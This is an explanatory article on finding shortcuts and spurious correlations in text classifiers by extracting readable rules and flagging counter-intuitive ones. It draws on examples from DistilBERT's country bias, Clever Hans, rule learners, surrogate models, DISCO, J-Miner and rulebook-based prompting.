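# Using counter-intuitive learned rules to detect spurious correlations in text models

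## What a surprising rule can reveal about a text model

Text classifiers assign a label to a piece of writing, such as "spam" to an email or "positive" to a film review. They learn from examples that people have labelled, and often come to rely on words that have nothing to do with the task but happened to accompany one label in those examples. One way to find such words is to write down what a model has learned as a set of rules, look for rules that contradict common sense, and work out where each came from.

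A popular sentiment classifier provides an example of such a rule. It is a version of DistilBERT, a compact relative of Google's language model BERT, trained further on SST-2, a collection of sentences and phrases from film reviews labelled positive or negative. Its model card (the documentation published with a model), Hugging Face's *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, reports 91.3% accuracy on held-out examples. The card also warns that changing only the country in the sentence "This film was filmed in COUNTRY" can reverse the prediction. The model gives a positive label a probability of 0.89 for France and 0.08 for Afghanistan.

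Nothing in the sentence justifies that, since it reports where a crew worked and expresses no opinion of the film. The task is to label what the writer expressed, not to guess "negative" because films shot in Afghanistan are often about war. The linguist Mark Liberman makes this point in Language Log's *Annals of AI bias* (2023), arguing that sentiment analysis should recover the feeling a writer intended, which can't be inferred from popular opinion of the things mentioned. He found similar oddities with food, including an almost entirely negative score for a proposal to go out for barbecue. The model had 3,727,871 downloads in the month before that post. Microsoft also offers it, and Microsoft Azure's *distilbert base uncased finetuned sst 2 english* repeats the warning about countries.

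The cause of the gap is less clear. Analytics India Magazine's *Why does DistilBERT love movies filmed in India, not Iraq?* records an exchange between Aurélien Géron, who had mapped the model's scores by country, and Nils Reimers, a researcher at Hugging Face. Géron suspected pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of unlabelled text. He noted that Germany scored negative while most of Western Europe did not, and attributed this to the Second World War. Reimers blamed the model's design, which has no neutral class, so the model must label a neutral sentence positive or negative. The missing class explains why the model must choose a label, but not why its choice depends on the country. Both explanations were conjectures, and they imply different fixes.

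### How a text model learns, and why the usual test misses the fault

In supervised learning, people collect texts and attach the right answer to each. A program then adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs come close to those answers. If the answers are categories, the result is a classifier. If they are quantities, such as a rating from one to five stars, it is a regression model. In both cases training usually means searching for the parameters θ that make this average as small as possible:

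(1/N) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is one of the N training texts, yᵢ is its label, f_θ(xᵢ) is the model's prediction and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the prediction gets worse. The formula doesn't specify which words are a proper basis for a decision, so training can lead the model to use any word that lowers the average penalty. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) adds that a model may even favour the wrong words, because they can be easier to learn than the proper evidence and less noisy. For example, a country's name is easier to detect than irony because the name is either present or absent.

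The standard safeguard is to hold back some labelled texts, often a random fifth, and measure the model's accuracy on those. This works well against a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but it does little to expose a spurious correlation. Suppose that 50 reviews in a collection mention Afghanistan, and that 45 of them are negative because whoever gathered the reviews happened to pick several grim war films. A random fifth will contain about ten of the 50, about nine of them negative. A model that treats the country's name as a sign of a negative review will get those nine right, and its test score will go up. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) makes the same point about fake-news and sarcasm detectors that relied on text length: "the shortcut is equally present in both splits".

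*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates the problem with a toy task: telling pictures of moons from pictures of stars. In the training pictures, the moons are smaller than the stars, and the two tend to appear in different places, so a rule based on shape, the number of white pixels, or location solves the task. People use shape, but a standard neural network trained on these pictures used location, and test pictures drawn in the same way could not have revealed this. The pixel-counting rule would fail on a test set with objects of random size, but someone has to think of making one.

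Testing a model on data from another source is an obvious but partial remedy. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) examined question answering, in which models find answers in a passage. It compared models trained on SQuAD, a standard dataset for the task, with models trained on the other datasets that researchers use as outside tests. With two exceptions, the models trained on those other datasets relied on SQuAD's shortcuts at least as much as the SQuAD model did. A model that relies on shortcuts can therefore pass an outside test because the outside data contain the same shortcuts. Another approach is to test whether a model can succeed with information that should be inadequate for the task. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used fake-news corpus, includes probes that use only the articles' metadata. If such a probe succeeds,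 the benchmark needs scrutiny before anyone credits the model.

### Clever Hans

Machine learning researchers named this fault after Hans, a horse that the schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof, and also seemed to read, spell and keep track of the calendar. A commission investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran experiments, published in 1907, in which he varied whether the questioner knew the answer.

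Hans, the horse, did much better when the questioner knew the answer. *Clever Hans*, by Pfungst, reports that when Hans had to tap a number shown on a card, 98% of his answers were right if the questioner knew the number and 8% if not. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the tests were repeated with the numbers known. Tests with blinders showed that he also relied on seeing the questioner, since 89% of his answers were right when he could and 6% when he certainly could not.

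The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without noticing when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst confirmed this by giving the signal on purpose. Asked to add 3 and 4, Hans tapped 14 if Pfungst stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap. The commission had been correct that nobody was cheating, and the horse's answers in public were right. But as long as every questioner knew the answer, the audience could have learned nothing new from more correct answers, much as a developer can't learn whether a model relies on a shortcut by using a test set from the same source as the training data.

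The machine-learning example that popularised the name "Clever Hans" came from image recognition. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard benchmark of 9,963 images. One was a neural network and the other was an older type of model based on Fisher vectors, which summarise local details of a picture. Their average precision on horses was almost the same, at 81.60 for the neural network and 80.45 for the older model. Heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that contributed most to a decision, highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network. For the older model, they highlighted the lower left corner, where a small source tag appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. The older model no longer recognised the horse when the tag was edited out,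 and it changed its answer from "car" to "horse" when the tag was pasted onto a picture of a sports car.

The tag had gone unnoticed for almost a decade in a dataset that researchers used constantly. The neural network also had a fault. It recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added at the edges of pictures to make them square, which was mostly plain blue for aeroplanes. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected heatmaps by eye, and found it only after a program had grouped the heatmaps by similarity. This is a good reason to search systematically instead of looking through examples until something seems odd.

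Text models have the same weakness. Niven and Kao traced a language model's apparent competence to statistical cues, which The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* calls a textbook case of the Clever Hans effect. In text, the cue is often a word or short phrase. Google Research's *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* gives the example of a film review in which "7 out of 10" is enough to produce a positive prediction, even if someone rewrites the rest as a complaint. The concern extends to large language models. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) examines whether simple features of benchmark questions predict the answers, and notes that in several older benchmarks a single word such as "not" was a strong clue to the answer.

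### Rules, spurious correlations and shortcuts

A *rule* is a statement that a pattern in the text (a word, a phrase or a combination) raises or lowers a model's prediction, or triggers a label. An example for a sentiment classifier is "The word 'Afghanistan' lowers the probability of 'positive'." This rule is *counter-intuitive* because its direction contradicts what an informed person would expect.

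A *spurious correlation* is a link between a text pattern and the label that holds in the training data but is not part of the task, so it may not hold elsewhere. A *shortcut* is a spurious correlation that the trained model uses. The distinction matters because a model can ignore many of the spurious correlations in its training data. *Clever Hans behaviour* means reaching right answers through a shortcut, so the fault does not show up in ordinary test scores.

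Some spurious correlations exist in the real world. Waterbirds, the running example in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, do spend more time near water, but a duck on a lawn is still a waterbird. Others are *sampling artefacts*, which arise from how someone chose or collected the training examples. The source tag on the horse pictures is one, because the tag is not a feature of horses.

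Statistics alone cannot show which correlations are spurious, because that depends on the task. Water in the background of a photo is irrelevant to classifying birds by anatomy, but it is the right evidence for classifying them by habitat. Even a perfect correlation can be spurious. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), which presents an automated system for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, starts from a purely statistical definition: an attribute A of a text is suspect if P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y), that is, if knowing the attribute changes the probability of a label. The word "excellent" in a positive review meets that condition as easily as the name of a country does, so the system needs further steps to filter out patterns that belong to the task. Telling the two kinds of pattern apart requires knowledge of the task, and checking rules against common sense is an easy way to apply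 that knowledge.

### From a surprising rule to a repaired model

The method has six steps.

1. **Extract rules.** Turn the model's behaviour into statements that a person can read, each linking a text pattern to a change in the prediction.
2. **Flag the surprising ones.** Compare the direction of each rule with what someone who knows the subject would expect.
3. **Trace the cause.** Go back to the training texts that contain the pattern and find out why they carry the labels they do. For the DistilBERT model this would mean looking up the country names in SST-2, and looking further back, to pretraining, if SST-2 offers no explanation.
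4. **Test the model's dependence.** Swap or remove the pattern while leaving the correct label unchanged, and see whether the prediction moves.
5. **Repair.** Change which training texts the model learns from, or how much each one counts, or else prevent the model from using the pattern at all.
6. **Check again.** Extract rules from the repaired model too, since it may have switched to another word that carries the same information.

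The middle steps are needed because a surprising rule doesn't prove by itself that the model relies on a spurious correlation. The rule may be correct and the expectation wrong, or the rule may describe the model inaccurately. The pattern may also just occur alongside something else in the text that drives the prediction.

Ravuru and Srivastava show that a model may not use a correlation present in its training data. They worked with MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The word "never" is associated with contradiction at an odds ratio of 2.86, meaning that the odds of that label are 2.86 times as high with the word as without it. If a third of the pairs without "never" were contradictions, about 59% of the pairs with it would be. A model could use the word as a strong clue to the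 label, but the researchers point out that the correlation does not establish that a model trained on MNLI does so. They edited the text to test ten suspicious patterns that had passed their statistical checks, and confirmed that BERT depended on nine of them and RoBERTa, a closely related model trained on the same data, on six.

On two sets of film reviews, one of them SST-2, the same procedure found no pattern that the model exploited. This result can be consistent with the gap between France and Afghanistan, although the two seem to conflict. Ravuru and Srivastava draw their candidate patterns from a sample of 5,000 labelled training texts. If Géron is right that this gap comes from pretraining, a search of those texts could easily miss it.

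## Obtaining rules from a text model

A rule can describe either a set of labelled texts or what a trained model does with them. The two kinds of rule can differ, as with the word "never" in MNLI. A surprising rule is evidence of a shortcut only if it describes the model, so it matters how someone obtained the rule.

Some text models consist of readable rules. BERT and similar models have millions of parameters and no such rules, so researchers fit rules to the models' predictions or internal activity. In a newer approach, a language model writes the rules in ordinary English.

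### Models that people can read directly

The simplest readable text model gives each word in its vocabulary a weight and adds up the weights of the words that occur in a text:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_V x_V

Here V is the number of words in the vocabulary, xⱼ is 1 if word j occurs in the text and 0 if it doesn't, wⱼ is the word's weight and b is a constant. In logistic regression, the usual version for two labels, the probability of "positive" is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Each weight is then a rule, because a word with weight w multiplies the odds of "positive" by e^w if the rest of the text stays the same. A weight of −0.7 for "Afghanistan" would roughly halve the odds. Anyone can inspect these rules by sorting the vocabulary by weight.

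Holding the other words in a review constant can produce surprising rules. Suppose that "Afghanistan" never occurs in a set of reviews without "war", and that 90% of the reviews with only "war" are negative, against 80% of those with both words. Most reviews that mention Afghanistan are negative, yet the word's weight is positive because it partly offsets the large negative weight on "war". Someone who read the weights one at a time could conclude that the model tends to rate reviews mentioning Afghanistan as positive, although it rates them as probably negative.

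Rule learners work with combinations of words instead of weights. In *Why was this cited?*, Beranová, Joachimiak and colleagues (2022) used two of them to find out what predicts an article's citations. They took 2,223 articles from CORD-19, a collection of research relevant to COVID-19, and divided each article's citations by its age in years. They split the articles into two nearly equal groups, "low" (up to two citations a year) and "high".

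One of the learners, CBA (Classification Based on Associations), starts from a table with a row for each article and a column for each word or other feature. It lists the combinations that occur often enough and turns them into candidate rules of the form {words} → label. Three numbers describe a candidate A → y, where A is the combination of words and y is the label:

- *Support* is P(A, y), the share of all texts that contain A and carry the label y. Some researchers give it as a count.
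- *Confidence* is P(y | A), the share of the texts containing A that carry the label.
- *Lift* is P(y | A) / P(y), the confidence divided by the label's share of all texts.

In one run, for example, the rule {bats} → high had a support of 47 articles, a confidence of 0.80 and a lift of 1.60. About 59 of the training articles mentioned bats, and 47 of those were in the high group. Half of all the articles were in that group, so the lift is 0.80/0.50 = 1.60. The odds ratio is about 4, because the odds of being in the high group were 47 to 12 for articles that mentioned bats and roughly even for the rest.

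CBA kept candidates with at least 1% support and at least 50% confidence, then ranked and pruned them. To classify an article, it goes down the list and applies the first rule that matches. A rule far down the list therefore applies only to articles that no earlier rule matched, so it can be misleading on its own.

When Beranová and colleagues combined the words of the abstracts with biomedical terms that other programs had detected, CBA returned 465 rules. *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning* (Balek, Sýkora and colleagues, 2025), a talk by some of the same researchers, gives the example {canine, cells} → low, which predicts few citations for an article whose abstract contains both words. Other rules linked camels and bats to many citations, and cats, cows and rats to few.

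Pruning removes redundant rules, so the ones that remain may not be typical. Beranová and colleagues therefore checked all 178,098 candidates. All 503 candidates that mentioned camels predicted "high", and all 162 that mentioned "feline" predicted "low". Candidates that mentioned mice were split, with 537 predicting "high" and 950 predicting "low". Pruning therefore did not create the pattern for camels and cats. The pattern may also have a sound explanation, since the coronaviruses of bats and camels are more closely related to the human SARS viruses than those of dogs and cats are. The researchers add that scientists may simply have studied bats more.

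The rules about authors are more troubling. Using only the authors' names, CBA reached 67% accuracy, one percentage point more than with the words of the abstracts. Among the rules that predicted few citations, one contained a western-sounding name and nearly 20 contained other names.

CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), the other learner, searches for the rule list that best balances errors against length. In this study, the penalty for each extra rule equalled the penalty for misclassifying 1% of the articles. CORELS returned a single test for the data that gave CBA 465 rules. It predicts "high" if the abstract contains "respiratory syndrome" and does not contain "sars patients", and "low" otherwise. This test doesn't mention the animals, yet its accuracy was 66%, against 67% for CBA. The absence of a surprising rule from a short list is therefore weak evidence that the data contain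 no such pattern.

Short rule lists can also make a correlation look stronger than it is. Given only the authors' names, CORELS learned a list that predicted "high" for any article with an author named Paul or Peter and "low" for the rest. The list was 51% accurate, which is close to guessing, even though it looks alarming.

The rules that CBA and CORELS learn are the model itself, so they describe its decisions exactly, but they do not describe any other model trained on the same articles. A neural network built on BERT reached 83% accuracy in the same study, well above any of the rule lists, and the lists do not explain the difference. The network's lead may not hold up, since its accuracy was only 66% on a later and much larger version of the collection. A CBA rule about names would be a reason to test the network for the same bias, but it would not prove that the network has it.

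Tsetlin machines, which Ole-Christoffer Granmo introduced in 2018, learn rules that rely heavily on the absence of words. Each rule, called a clause, joins conditions with AND, and each condition requires a word to be present or absent. A clause in a sentiment model might be "good" AND NOT "not" AND NOT "but". Some clauses vote for a label and others vote against it, and the machine adds up the votes.

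Each clause has a counter for every possible condition that determines whether the clause includes it, and training moves these counters up and down. When a clause matches a text with the right label, training tends to add conditions that the text meets. When it matches a text with the wrong label, training tends to add a condition that the text fails, so that the clause stops matching. Negation makes the clauses precise, but it can also make a shortcut harder to spot. Any review lacks most of the vocabulary, so a clause can accumulate a long list of words that must be absent. If a clause that votes for "positive" includes NOT "Afghanistan", it casts no vote on any review that mentions the country, and a reader who looks only for words that count against a film would miss this.

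### Fitting rules to an opaque model

To get rules from a model that people can't interpret, researchers often train an interpretable model, called a surrogate, to imitate it.

1. Run the opaque model on a large set of texts and record its predictions.
2. Put the original labels aside and pair each text with the model's prediction.
3. Train a linear model, a decision tree or a rule list on these pairs.
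4. On new texts, count how often the surrogate gives the same answer as the model.

The last step measures fidelity:

fidelity = (1/N) Σ 1[g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

Here f is the opaque model, g is the surrogate, and 1[…] equals 1 when the two agree on text xᵢ and 0 when they don't. Fidelity compares the surrogate's answers with the model's, whereas accuracy compares them with the correct labels. Someone looking for the model's faults wants a surrogate that copies its mistakes, which raises fidelity but lowers accuracy. Many methods use such a surrogate, including RuleSHAP, which combines rule fitting with estimates of how much each feature contributes.

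Surrogates built from words can imitate a model poorly. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to classify texts on six two-way tasks: spam in text messages, sentiment, formality, film reviews, toxicity and sarcasm. For comparison with their own method, they then fitted linear surrogates that could use only the most informative words in the text. On the five tasks with enough suitable words, surrogates with 32 words reached an average fidelity of 74.6%. Across all six tasks, always giving the more common answer would have matched between 50% and 57% of the models' decisions.

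Fidelity varied widely around this average. With 16 words, it was 92.3% for spam and 61.0% for toxicity, probably because spam messages share a vocabulary ("cash", "click") in a way that toxic comments do not. The surrogates also did badly on the texts for which an auditor needs them most, the 281 test texts that the classifiers got wrong. On these, the 16-word surrogates gave the same wrong answer only 50.9% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would.

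*DISCO* (Zhang, Setty and colleagues, 2024) uses a three-stage method to find individual phrases that push the model towards a label, rather than trying to imitate the whole model.

The method first collects every sequence of words that occurs often enough in the training texts. For the film reviews in SST-2, a sequence had to be two to ten tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one) and occur in at least 100 texts.

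The second stage runs the model on the training texts and measures how strongly each sequence s goes with each prediction y. The measure is normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(s, y) = log[P(y | s) / P(y)] / −log P(s, y)

The ratio inside the first logarithm is the lift, and P(s, y) is the support, except that y now stands for the model's prediction instead of the true label. The score runs from −1, when s and y never occur together, through 0, when they are independent, to 1, when they always occur together. DISCO discards sequences with low scores.

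A strong association could still arise because the phrase and the prediction both reflect what the text means. The third stage therefore inserts the phrase into unrelated texts for which the model gives each label a probability near one half. DISCO keeps the rule if the model's average probability for the label then exceeds 0.7. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary dataset in which every book review is positive and every film review is negative. A model trained on it might classify "this book is badly written" as positive. To test whether "this book" is responsible, DISCO would attach the phrase to neutral words such as "is on the table" and check whether the prediction stays positive.

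The share of candidates that the insertion test removes varies widely. With BERT on SST-2, the NPMI filter cut 125 frequent sequences to 67, and the insertion test cut those to 17. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, the insertion test removed only three of 130 candidates. Perhaps nearly all of these candidates influenced the model's predictions, or perhaps the test was too easy to pass.

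The 17 rules for SST-2 included one that "in its" predicts a positive label, which the meaning of the words doesn't justify. Ravuru and Srivastava found no exploited pattern in the same dataset, but the two results conflict less than they appear to, because Zhang and colleagues judged most of the widely applicable rules for SST-2 to be correct. DISCO could still miss a country's name, because a name that appears in only a few dozen reviews would never become a candidate.

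Nobody knows all the shortcuts in a real model, so Zhang and colleagues planted some by adding strings such as "one two three four" to the start of training texts, but not test texts. They added the strings to either 20% or 80% of the training texts, and either 60% or 90% of the texts with a string had the same label. At 80% and 90%, DISCO recovered the planted strings on every dataset except SST-2, with a detection rate of 100% on MultiRC. A strong link between a string and one label helped detection more than high frequency did.

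These conditions make detection easier, because a fixed string that appears in 80% of the texts and predicts the label nine times out of ten is far more conspicuous than 50 reviews that mention Afghanistan. The experiment shows that DISCO can retrieve a frequent, fixed phrase, but it does not establish a general detection rate for shortcuts. The paper is also inconsistent about how much the planted shortcuts hurt performance. Its abstract attributes an 18.8% drop to them, but its results section describes their effect on test performance as minimal.

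The insertion test can produce garbled text, such as "this part 't seem to breathtaking", and a model may react to that differently than to normal English. People must also judge which rules are wrong reasons for a prediction. Four machine-learning developers who did this agreed completely about the rules from MultiRC, but their agreement was slightly worse than chance for the rules that an older type of neural network had learned from SST-2. Those rules included very short patterns such as "n't" → negative, which one person can call a sensible clue and another a shortcut.

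### Rules over the model's internal states

Rules about words and phrases work badly when a model responds to something that no particular word expresses. Gao and colleagues therefore took the variables for their rules from inside the classifier.

A language model processes a text in layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. J-Miner uses the Jacobian lens to translate hidden states into words. Roughly, the lens estimates which words a state would make the model more likely to produce. J-Miner records the top three words at every position in the later layers and combines them into one set for the whole text. It leaves out the names of the labels because they would give away the answer.

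Each remaining word becomes a variable that is on or off for a given text. J-Miner drops variables that are on in fewer than 3% of texts. It ranks the others by how much more often they are on when the classifier predicts one label than when it predicts the other, and keeps the top K. It then fits a scorecard to the classifier's predictions:

z(c) = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_K c_K

Here cⱼ is 1 if variable j is on and 0 if it is off, and the scorecard predicts the positive class when z is above zero. A linear model over words uses the same formula, so all the improvement in fidelity comes from the choice of variables.

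Scorecards that used internal variables reproduced much more of the classifiers' behavior than surrogates that used words. On the five tasks where 32 words reproduced 74.6% of the classifiers' decisions, a single internal variable reproduced 80.4%. Across all six tasks, scorecards reproduced an average of 76.7% of decisions with one variable and 88.8% with 16. The results for 16 variables ranged from 75.0% for sarcasm to 98.3% for spam. On texts that the classifiers got wrong, the scorecards gave the same wrong answer 66.2% of the time, compared with 50.9% for the word-based surrogates.

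A variable called "worse" is on when the lens decodes "worse" from the hidden states, even if the text does not contain the word. In the message "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the variables "bad", "worse" and "amazing" are all on, although only "bad" occurs in the text. The lens decodes "amazing" at the token "soooo", perhaps because the drawn-out spelling often accompanies enthusiasm. The negative weights on "bad" and "worse" outweigh the positive weight on "amazing", so the scorecard labels the message negative, as the classifier does.

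On average, a variable's name appeared in the text only 9.8% of the times the variable was on. Fidelity hardly changed, at 88.6%, when Gao and colleagues ignored those matches and refitted the scorecards, but it fell to 63.3% when they used only the matches.

The scorecards can pick up a shortcut even when writers express the cue in many different words. But a rule with a surprising name, such as one in which "Germany" lowers a rating, would not mean that the classifier reacts to that word. The auditor would first have to find out which parts of the text activate the variable.

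J-Miner records the positions at which the lens read each variable, so a user can delete the words behind a variable and see whether the classifier's output changes. In one comment that the classifier had labelled toxic, the lens read "hate" at the words "dark" and "shameless". Deleting those two words changed the label to non-toxic, while deleting "won" and "best" did not. Gao and colleagues repeated such deletions across the six tasks, removing the words behind the most influential variable and checking whether the classifier's score moved in the direction the scorecard implied. It did in 51% to 74% of cases, depending on the task, on average 12 percentage points more often than when they deleted the same number of random words. The scorecards therefore carry information about what influences the classifier, but they are far from reliable for a single text.

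Two further results suggest caution in relying on fidelity. Gao and colleagues kept the same internal variables but fitted the weights to the correct labels instead of the classifier's predictions. The new scorecards matched the classifier just as well, at 88.7%. Much of the agreement must therefore come from the classifier and scorecards both doing the task well, which reveals little about how the classifier does it. Gao and colleagues also trained a small separate model to predict the variables from the text. One way of training it raised fidelity from 91.1% to 93.3% but made its predictions of the variables less accurate, so a set of rules can match a model's answers more closely while representing its reasons less well.

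### Rules in plain language

Every rule so far consists of words, or of variables named with words. In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) have language models write rules as a person would. Their algorithm, SPO4SOP, produces a rulebook in which each rule has a label, a description of when it applies and a list of exceptions. One rule predicts whether a hospital patient will soon be readmitted. It applies to cancer patients who leave hospital while the disease is unstable or under intensive treatment. It excludes stable patients who have not started cancer treatment and have no new complications.

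The algorithm starts with an empty rulebook and a batch of labelled texts. A language model applies the current rules to each text and gives a default label if none fits. If a rule applied and its label was wrong, a language model drafts an exception to it. If no rule applied and the default was wrong, a language model describes what the rulebook missed and writes a new rule. The algorithm adds all drafts to a pool and selects the small set that works best on separate validation texts, with a penalty for each additional rule. It stores the result of applying each rule to each text, so it can compare many combinations without running the language model again.

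With GPT-4.1 mini as the classifier, the rulebook raised macro-F1 (an accuracy measure that gives each label equal importance) from 0.517 to 0.597 on hospital readmissions. The gain was smaller on legal contracts, from 0.743 to 0.790, and slight on predicting which conference papers reviewers accept, from 0.789 to 0.795. The benefit also depends on the model that interprets the rules. With Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, the rulebook improved the results for readmissions but made them worse on the other two tasks.

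SPO4SOP learns rules from labelled texts, rather than extracting them from an existing classifier, and puts them into the classifier's prompt. Unlike a surrogate's rules, they directly influence the classifier's decisions. But the language model still has to decide whether a disease counts as "unstable", and it could base that decision on an irrelevant word. Zhou and colleagues then train a smaller model on reasoning guided by the rulebook and improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from whether its own attempts succeed. The finished model has no rulebook in its prompt, so the rulebook is evidence of what shaped the model, but the model's behaviour may since have moved away from it.

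A milder use of the same idea keeps an ordinary rule learner but changes its input features. Balek and colleagues point out that word-level rules are repetitive, with separate rules for "camel" and "dromedary", and that 465 of them are hard to interpret. They had GPT-4o propose about 20 broader features from 40 sample rows of a dataset, and a smaller model filled in the values for every text. Replacing word counts with these features raised accuracy from 91% to 93% on reports of food hazards but lowered it from 77% to 59% on sorting bank customers' queries.

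Broad features make rules shorter, but they can also hide the correlations an auditor is looking for. If a column records only whether an abstract is "rigorous", no rule can reveal that the language model's ratings of rigour depend on the authors' country. On the other hand, one feature that GPT-4o proposed for detecting hate speech was whether a text mentions an ethnic group. A rule that predicts "hate speech" from that feature alone would be easy to recognise as suspicious, and it would replace dozens of rules about particular groups. UNMASK also relies on machine-written patterns, though it tests them against the model it audits.

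### What the rules can express, and when they mislead

The choice of route determines which shortcuts can appear at all.

| Route | What a rule can contain | Which model it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | One word and its weight | Itself, exactly |
| CBA | A combination of words or other columns | Itself, exactly |
| CORELS, Tsetlin machine | Present and absent words or other columns | Itself, exactly |
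| Surrogate | Whatever the chosen readable model allows | An opaque model, approximately |
| DISCO | A phrase (consecutive words, in the experiments) | An opaque model's reaction to the phrase |
| J-Miner | Internal variables with words as names | An opaque model, approximately |
| SPO4SOP | A condition in English, with exceptions | A language model with the rules in its prompt |

Rules made only of words can't express some shortcuts. If a fake-news detector relies on text length, the search will find no rule about length unless someone adds a column for it to the data, as Beranová and colleagues did for journal quality. A search through words alone would instead produce rules about words that happen to be common in long articles.

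Low fidelity can create a surprising rule in a similar way. Suppose an auditor fits a 32-word surrogate to a sentiment model using 1,000 reviews, 40 of which mention Afghanistan. The model labels 32 of these 40 negative because they contain words such as "harrowing", "bleak" or "grim". Each of those words is too rare to be on the surrogate's list, but "Afghanistan" is common enough, so the surrogate learns the rule "Afghanistan" → negative. The rule has a confidence of 0.80 even though the country's name has no effect on the model's predictions.

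The other eight reviews would reveal the mistake, because they mention the country, lack the gloomy words and receive a positive label. But they are only 0.8% of the total, and a surrogate with a fidelity of 75% disagrees with the model on 250 of the 1,000 reviews. Even a surrogate with a fidelity of 99% could disagree with the model on all eight.

Overall fidelity is therefore weak evidence for any single rule. A better test is to calculate fidelity on only the texts that match the rule, and to read those on which the surrogate and the model disagree. Even perfect agreement on the matching texts would not show whether the country's name or a gloomy word caused the model's prediction if the two always appeared together. Separating their effects requires changing one and leaving the other in place.

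## How a surprising rule differs from a spurious one

A rule can describe a model accurately without showing whether the model is flawed. Whether a rule is surprising depends on what people expect, while whether it is spurious depends on the task, so a rule can be one without the other. An auditor who treats the two as the same will change some models that were already right and miss shortcuts that agree with common sense.

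### Measuring surprise

Measuring surprise means comparing the direction a model has learned with the direction people expect. In a linear model, the learned direction is the sign of a word's weight. The expected direction is harder to get, because asking people about thousands of words takes a lot of work. In *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) tried using a language model in place of people.

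The researchers first trained a logistic regression model for each of five categories of Amazon products, including car products, electronics and pet supplies. Each model learned from 200,000 reviews, half with one star and half with five. The features were single words, excluding very common ones such as "the". On 10,000 other reviews, every model scored at least 0.90 on F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The researchers then took the 200 words with the highest weights in each model and the 200 with the lowest.

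BART, a language model that can estimate whether one statement follows from another, supplied the expectations. This ability lets it classify text without training on labelled examples of the task, which researchers call zero-shot classification. For each word w, BART estimated P(positive | w), the probability that the word is positive in Amazon reviews of that category. Qu and colleagues set cut-offs at 0.2 and 0.8:

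- If w raises the prediction but P(positive | w) is below 0.2, the rule contradicts expectation.
- If w lowers the prediction but P(positive | w) is above 0.8, the rule also contradicts expectation.
- If P(positive | w) lies between the cut-offs, there is no clear expectation to contradict. Qu and colleagues still counted these words as unintuitive, whichever way they pointed.

BART's probabilities were checked against the judgments of 300 people recruited online. Each of 600 words was judged by five of them as positive, negative or "not sure". These answers counted as 1, 0 and 0.5, and a word's score was the average of its five answers. A word that one person called positive and three called negative, with one unsure, would score 0.3. The correlation between these scores and BART's probabilities was 0.91.

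This is a strong result for product reviews, but it concerns the sentiment a word conveys, not whether the word is proper evidence. Many people would probably label "Afghanistan" negative if they had to choose, and a language model trained on human writing might well do the same. A rule that the country's name lowers a film's rating would then count as expected, although no informed person thinks the filming location should matter.

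Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, discuss a stricter standard, by which one model is more "justifiable" than another if it violates fewer of the constraints that the user's prior knowledge imposes. One constraint might be that a certain feature can only raise a prediction. An auditor could also write down, before seeing any rules, that country names should have no effect.

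### When a surprising rule is right

The word "problems" raises the predicted rating in Qu and colleagues' classifiers because satisfied customers write "no more problems" or "without any problems". The word "fit" lowers the predicted rating of car products because customers expect a part to fit, so they rarely praise it when it does but complain when it doesn't. An expectation about a word can also be right for one product category and wrong for another. For example, "minutes" points to praise for car products, which people install in minutes, but to complaint for pet supplies that break in minutes.

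These rules are crude summaries of real patterns. For example, a review from a customer who had "nothing but problems" would get a higher predicted rating for using the word. But the rules held on new reviews. For the next part of the study, the researchers chose only words whose removal made a classifier significantly worse, so deleting such words because they look suspicious would do harm.

The reasons are hard to guess from the words alone. Each of the 300 participants saw four unintuitive words. For each word, they judged whether it pointed to praise or complaint, listed situations in which a reviewer would use it that way, and decided whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. The 50 participants who had no help performed at the level of random guessing. They chose the direction the classifier had learned 50% of the time, and in 25% of all cases they both chose that direction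 and accepted the word as strong evidence.

The other 250 people worked in five groups of 50, each with different help. Some saw 25 positive and 25 negative reviews containing the word. Others saw common phrases containing it, or a pie chart of how many reviews with the word were positive and negative. The table shows where each kind of help was statistically significantly better than no help.

| Help | Right direction | Right direction and accepted as evidence | Valid situations listed |
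|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | No | Yes | Yes |
| Phrases | Yes | No (p = 0.056) | Yes |
| Pie chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reviews and pie chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Phrases and pie chart | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The pie chart alone led people to the right answer but did not help them explain it. They also did not find it more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than having no tool. Phrases and the chart together worked best. None of the tools made people more confident in their answers.

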